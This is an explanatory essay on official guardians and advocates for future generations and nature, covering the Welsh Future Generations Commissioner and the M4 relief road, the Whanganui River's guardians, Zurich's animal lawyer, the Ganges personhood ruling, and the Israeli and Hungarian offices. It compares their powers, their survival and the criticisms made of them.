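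### The M4 relief road

The office's best-known case concerns the Welsh Government's plan to build a relief road for the M4 motorway across protected wetlands south of Newport, in south Wales, where the motorway is often congested. Howe argued against the road during a public inquiry. The inspector recommended building it, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019.

According to *A U-turn too far* (Black, 2026), Drakeford cancelled the road on grounds of cost and environmental damage. The road would have cost well over a billion pounds, and wildlife groups had also fought it for years. The Act may have made it easier for him to reject the inspector's advice, but a first minister might have done the same without Howe's influence.

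The argument has since resumed. On 6 October 2026 Walker urged the new Plaid Cymru government not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). That afternoon ministers announced an 18-month study of road options (Nation.Cymru, 2026, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road*). The government has ruled out the old route, but the study could still recommend a new motorway or bigger tunnels. *In search of the least best solution* (Ames, 2026) points out that an earlier review hadn't considered tolls or road charges because the government wasn't pursuing them.

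Labour, the party that cancelled the road, now wants one too. Groves (2026), in *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*, describes the party's motion of 21 October, in which it called the government's plans inadequate. So even if Howe helped to stop the road in 2019, the Act doesn't prevent a later government from building one. Walker can only object in public, as he did when he called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales.

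### Has the Welsh Act changed anything else?

The Auditor General for Wales reported in 2025 that the Act was changing conversations and influencing long-term planning, but that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit thought. He concluded that it wasn't driving the intended system-wide change. The former minister Jane Davidson, who helped to launch the idea, said the UK Foreign Office had described the Act as giving Wales more "soft power" than it had ever had. But the Senedd committee found that the nearly 350 members of the public it consulted generally knew little about the Act.

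Howe and other witnesses acknowledged that it is hard to prove the Act caused any particular decision. The Welsh Government brought in a researcher to design an evaluation, but said it couldn't assume that later ministers would want to carry it out.

The commissioner's office is more positive about its record. Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an imaginary ten-year-old in the Wales of 2050. She thanks people alive today for their difficult decisions and tells them, "Because of you, Cymru [Wales] is top of the world." Like the future people in Allen Tough's letter, Ameerah shares the views of whoever invented her. The foreword would have been more useful if it had imagined the complaints a real ten-year-old in 2050 will probably have.

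### Two guardians for the Whanganui River

New Zealand created guardians for the Whanganui River as part of a settlement with Whanganui Māori, who had pursued claims over the river for generations. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* makes the river a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. Two people jointly hold an office called Te Pou Tupua, which acts as the river's "human face". The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, the government nominates the other, and the nominators appoint both jointly.

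Waatea News' *Turia appointed human face of Whanganui River* (2017) names the first guardians as Tariana Turia, a former member of parliament, and Turama Hawira, an educator. They had three-year terms and a NZ$30 million fund to administer for projects connected with the river. Turia stepped down in 2021, and the iwi and the government chose Keria Ponga to replace her, according to RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River* (2021).

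The guardians must protect the river's health and well-being and uphold four values, including "I am the River and the River is me". The Act defines health and well-being to include social, cultural and economic health, so the guardians don't have to show that the river has interests apart from those of the people who live with it. The definition also means that the same two guardians have to argue for both sides if a project would bring jobs but harm fish.

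Scholars disagree about how closely this arrangement reflects Māori thought. According to *Justifying Representation of Future Generations and Nature* (Lawrence 2022), the legal scholar Catherine Iorns Magallanes sees in it the Māori principle of kaitiakitanga, or guardianship. Tanasescu objects that Māori philosophy doesn't make humans the guardians of the environment, because the kaitiaki who inhabit a place are not human.

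The guardians can speak in any official process that the law entitles them to join, but the Act mainly constrains the officials who make decisions about the river. Under some laws, these officials must "recognise and provide for" the river's status and values. Under others, they need only have "particular regard" to them. In both cases, any written decision must explain how the officials complied. A council could treat the river's status as a decisive reason to refuse a gravel quarry, but the Act explicitly preserves the council's discretion, so it could also approve the quarry and explain why.

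The Act also doesn't change existing private property rights or rights to water and fish. A hydroelectric scheme was already diverting water from the river's headwaters when Parliament passed the Act, and the river's new status didn't stop it. If the valley in our dam hearing had a similar law, the panel could still dam the river but would have to give written reasons for doing so.

The guardians are easier to correct than most advocates for nature. They have to report to the iwi, the Auditor-General audits them, and the nominators can choose someone else when a term ends. Many iwi members regard the river as an ancestor and live beside it, so they are likely to notice if a guardian neglects it.

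It is hard to name a decision that the guardians have changed. The river got its legal status, its fund and the government's share of the riverbed from the settlement, which iwi leaders negotiated before the office existed. The lack of well-known victories could mean that the guardians have achieved nothing, or that they persuade councils early enough that they don't have to oppose them in public. The Act was still in force in July 2026, when Parliament amended a clause that treats the river as a public body under a law on outdoor access.

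### Zurich's lawyer for animals

In 1991, 83 per cent of voters in the Swiss canton of Zurich supported creating a public advocate for animals. The cantonal government appointed a lawyer to represent animals in criminal cases against people accused of mistreating them. The third and last advocate, Antoine Goetschel, served from 2007 to 2010.

This job was narrower than the Welsh or New Zealand ones, and its powers were much more definite. In Swissinfo's *Lawyer lends his voice to the animals* (2009), Goetschel explained that he heard about each case from the start of the investigation and could intervene if the authorities hadn't ordered the right examinations or called the right witnesses. Switzerland already had animal protection laws, so he only had to argue that somebody had broken them, not work out what a good life for an animal would be.

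Goetschel's most famous client was a pike weighing about 10 kilograms, which an angler had fought for around ten minutes, pulled out of Lake Zurich and eaten. Paterson (2010) reports in *The hoof, the whole hoof...Swiss to vote on legal rights for animals* that Goetschel said the angler should have cut the line. Goetschel lost the case in February 2010. HeraldNet's *Legal eagles?* quotes him as saying "Fish don't get much sympathy" and reports that the case had amused Swiss anglers.

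A few weeks later, Swiss voters decided whether every canton should have an animal advocate. According to the subheading of Paterson's article, published the day before, 70 per cent of voters were expected to support the idea. Instead, 70.5 per cent rejected it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are public advocates for animal rights needed?*. Even in Zurich, which had had an advocate for nearly two decades, 63.5 per cent voted no. Some of them may still have been content with their own advocate but opposed to requiring one in every canton. The pike case probably lost the proposal some votes, though nobody can say how many.

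Ellner (2010), in *Die Stimme der Tiere verstummt* (The Animals' Voice Falls Silent), reports that some members of the cantonal parliament called for the office's abolition after the referendum. But the parliament had just abolished it by accident, when it approved a revision of criminal procedure without noticing that one change eliminated the position. The post disappeared at the end of the year, and a lawyer in the canton's veterinary office took over the work. The chief veterinarian expected her office to handle cases just as well.

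Zurich offers the best evidence that an official advocate made a practical difference. Over ten years, it dealt with between 92 and 190 cases of offences against animals a year, more than any other canton, including 172 in 2009. Valais recorded six in total from 2001 to 2009. Zurich had roughly four times as many people, so at Zurich's rate Valais would have had about 40 cases in 2009 alone.

The Foundation for the Animal in the Law credits the advocate for this difference. Goetschel helped to found it, so its opinion isn't independent, and Zurich's police and prosecutors may have been keener to pursue cases than those in Valais anyway. But people in Valais are unlikely to have been so much kinder to animals, and a lawyer who reads every file seems likely to be part of the explanation. The figures don't measure how many animals suffered less as a result.

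### Guardians who didn't want the job

On 20 March 2017, the day New Zealand's river law received royal assent, the High Court of Uttarakhand in India granted legal personhood to two far larger rivers, the Ganges and the Yamuna, and all their tributaries (*Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand*, 2017). The ruling used several of the same phrases as the New Zealand law, including "human face", but set up few of the same institutions.

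The judges reasoned from Indian law on Hindu idols. An idol can own property and go to court, but somebody has to act for it, as a guardian acts for a child. Hindus worship both rivers, which the judges said were losing "their very existence". They concluded that the rivers needed legal personality too, and named three officials to act as their parents: the director of a national programme to clean the Ganges, Uttarakhand's chief secretary (the head of its civil service) and its advocate general (the state government's lawyer).

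The choice of guardians was odd, because in the same judgment the judges complained that Uttarakhand and the neighbouring state of Uttar Pradesh were failing to cooperate over a board to manage the Ganges. They called this "a sign of non-governance" and then put two of Uttarakhand's most senior officials in charge of the river. They also told the advocate general to represent the rivers in every legal case, although the state, his usual client, might well be on the other side.

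That happened almost at once, because the state government appealed. According to Down To Earth, it feared that flood victims could sue the rivers' guardians. If the Ganges is a person with legal duties, somebody presumably has to pay for its flood damage. Bar and Bench reports a further objection, that the ruling hadn't taken into account that the rivers also flow through other states.

These were fair questions. The Indian judges left liability unsettled, but New Zealand's Parliament had already dealt with it. Under its Act, the guardians aren't personally liable for what they do in good faith, and their office is responsible for the river's liabilities.

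On 7 July 2017 the Supreme Court of India, in *State of Uttarakhand v. Mohd. Salim* (2017), suspended the ruling in a single sentence without giving reasons. According to the court's record, the state had lawyers present but the other side was absent, so nobody spoke for the rivers. The rivers had been legal persons for 109 days. The appeal was still pending that November.

Those 109 days are unlikely to have made either river cleaner. The parts of the judgment most likely to change anything did not concern legal personality. For example, the judges gave a local official seven days to evict two occupants from government land or be suspended, unless the Supreme Court intervened.

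### How do such offices lose their power?

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed the retired judge Shlomo Shoham as commissioner. He could demand information from the government and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which in practice let him delay it. Two researchers told the Senedd committee that the post was abolished after one term because it had such considerable powers. Some members of the Knesset also disliked the cost. Ekeli's proposal to let representatives of the future postpone laws would probably meet the same resistance.

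Hungary's parliament weakened a similar office without abolishing it. In 2008 it elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp as its first commissioner for future generations. He could investigate complaints on his own authority and call on polluters to stop. In 2012 Hungary merged its ombudsmen into one office, where the advocate for future generations became a deputy. The deputy can propose an investigation, but the chief ombudsman decides whether to open it. The post also lost most of its own staff.

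The deputy still has some influence. In 2018 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let people drill certain wells without a permit. The deputy had criticised the law as a threat to groundwater, but Hungary's president brought the case, so the deputy can claim at most part of the credit.

Governments can therefore disable an advocate's office without arguing that future people or animals don't matter. They can merge it into a larger one, let the advocate's term run out, or keep the budget too small for investigations. Zurich's politicians disabled their advocate's office unintentionally.

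Since December 2024, the European Commission has had a member responsible for fairness between generations, Glenn Micallef, who also covers youth, culture and sport. The Commission proposes EU laws, so he may be able to influence them at an early stage, but he isn't an independent advocate who can investigate his colleagues.

### Comparing the offices

| Office | Who appoints it | Mandate | Main power | Who can correct it | Decisions changed |
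|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wales, since 2016 | Welsh ministers | Promote long-term thinking | Investigate and recommend | Ministers, the Senedd, auditors | Some claimed, none easy to prove |
| Whanganui, since 2017 | Iwi and government together | Speak for the river and protect its well-being | Take part in official decisions | Iwi, government, Auditor-General | None clearly due to the guardians |
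| Zurich, 1992–2010 | Cantonal government | Represent animals in criminal cases | See files and intervene | Judges, the canton, voters | Probably more prosecutions |
| Ganges and Yamuna, 2017 | Two judges | Protect the rivers | Go to court for them | Higher court | None known |
| Israel, 2001–2006 | Knesset | Advise on later generations' interests | Delay bills | Knesset | Hard to separate from ordinary politics |
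| Hungary, since 2008 | Parliament | Protect later generations' environment | Investigate, now only through the chief ombudsman | Parliament, chief ombudsman | Contributed to some court cases |

Every corrector in the table is a living person or a body of living people. The Whanganui office comes closest to giving a say to those with the strongest ties to what it represents.

Of the offices in the table with strong powers, Israel's and Zurich's no longer exist and Hungary's is much weaker than it was. Six cases are too few to show that strong powers make an office less likely to last, and these three were closed or weakened in different ways. Hungary's was weakened while the government was rewriting the whole constitution. Still, anyone designing such an office should expect its opponents to have a say in whether it survives.

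### Do guardians take decisions away from elected politicians?

Voters usually have no direct way to remove a guardian, so critics worry that guardians will take decisions that belong to elected lawmakers.

This objection fits the Ganges ruling well. Policy Circle's *Legal personhood to sacred rivers* describes the ruling as a striking example of Indian courts deciding matters that belong to legislatures and governments. The judges said the two rivers are central to the lives of half of India's population. Yet two judges in one state changed the rivers' legal status after hearing a petition about other matters, and no legislature debated who should pay for floods.

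It fits the other cases much less well. So far, elected politicians have limited guardians far more than guardians have limited them. Elected politicians created the Welsh, New Zealand, Israeli and Hungarian offices, and voters approved Zurich's. The Welsh commissioner can't overrule a council, and New Zealand's law preserves officials' discretion. Even in Israel, the commissioner could only delay a bill, and the Knesset remained free to pass it.

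Zurich's animal advocate handled well over a hundred cases a year, working about half time for 70,000 francs, or roughly 400 francs per case. These were prosecutions for acts such as pouring petrol over a guinea pig and setting it alight, which most people would want a court to hear. Critics also fear endless lawsuits, but nobody else could go to court as the animals' official advocate, so there was little room for a litigation industry to develop.

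Several witnesses told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that nobody had successfully used Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act to challenge a public body's decision. Campaigners had tried to use it in planning disputes over fast-food outlets and failed. Caer Smyth, an academic who gave evidence, thought courts could enforce some of the Act's duties, but these mostly concern how a body reaches a decision. A council that lost in court might therefore have to consider future generations properly, but could then approve the same outlet.

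Lawsuits are a more realistic worry where anyone may sue on nature's behalf, as in Ecuador, where a case about a toad delayed a road. But one such case does not amount to endless litigation, and a government that is still worried can appoint a single guardian, as Zurich did. The disadvantage is that if the guardian is lazy or loyal to someone else, no one can act in her place.

### Are they only symbolic?

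The most damaging criticism is that public bodies can appear to follow the Welsh Act without letting it affect their decisions. The Caerphilly Observer quotes Mick Antoniw, a Labour politician who helped to scrutinise the original bill, warning that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise". The Institute of Welsh Affairs worries about "future-generations washing", in which public bodies borrow the Act's language while undermining it. For example, a council could easily decide what to build and add a paragraph about future generations afterwards.

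Defenders reply that the Act is meant to change habits, which takes longer than ten years. The Auditor General found that it had influenced some planning and day-to-day decisions, so it isn't purely symbolic. Some witnesses also feared that stricter enforcement would make public bodies concentrate on complying with rules instead of cooperating. That could happen, but without the evaluation that the government hasn't promised to carry out, it is hard to see how the commissioner could tell a slow change of habits from no change.

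Symbols can also matter to the people they are for. The Whanganui settlement included an apology from the Crown, and its law recognises what Māori had long said about their river. That would be worth something to Māori even if the guardians never changed a planning decision, though it does less for the river's fish.

Zurich's advocate escaped this criticism largely because he had specific rules to enforce. If a farmer gave his cattle less exercise than the law required, the advocate could ask a court to punish the farmer. Wales's commissioner can usually say only that a public body should have thought harder about the future, and the body can reply that it thought hard enough.

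A guardian for the eels might accomplish little at the dam hearing if the panel only had to consider what she said. She could do much more if a law set a minimum flow for the river and let her sue the company whenever the gauge showed less.
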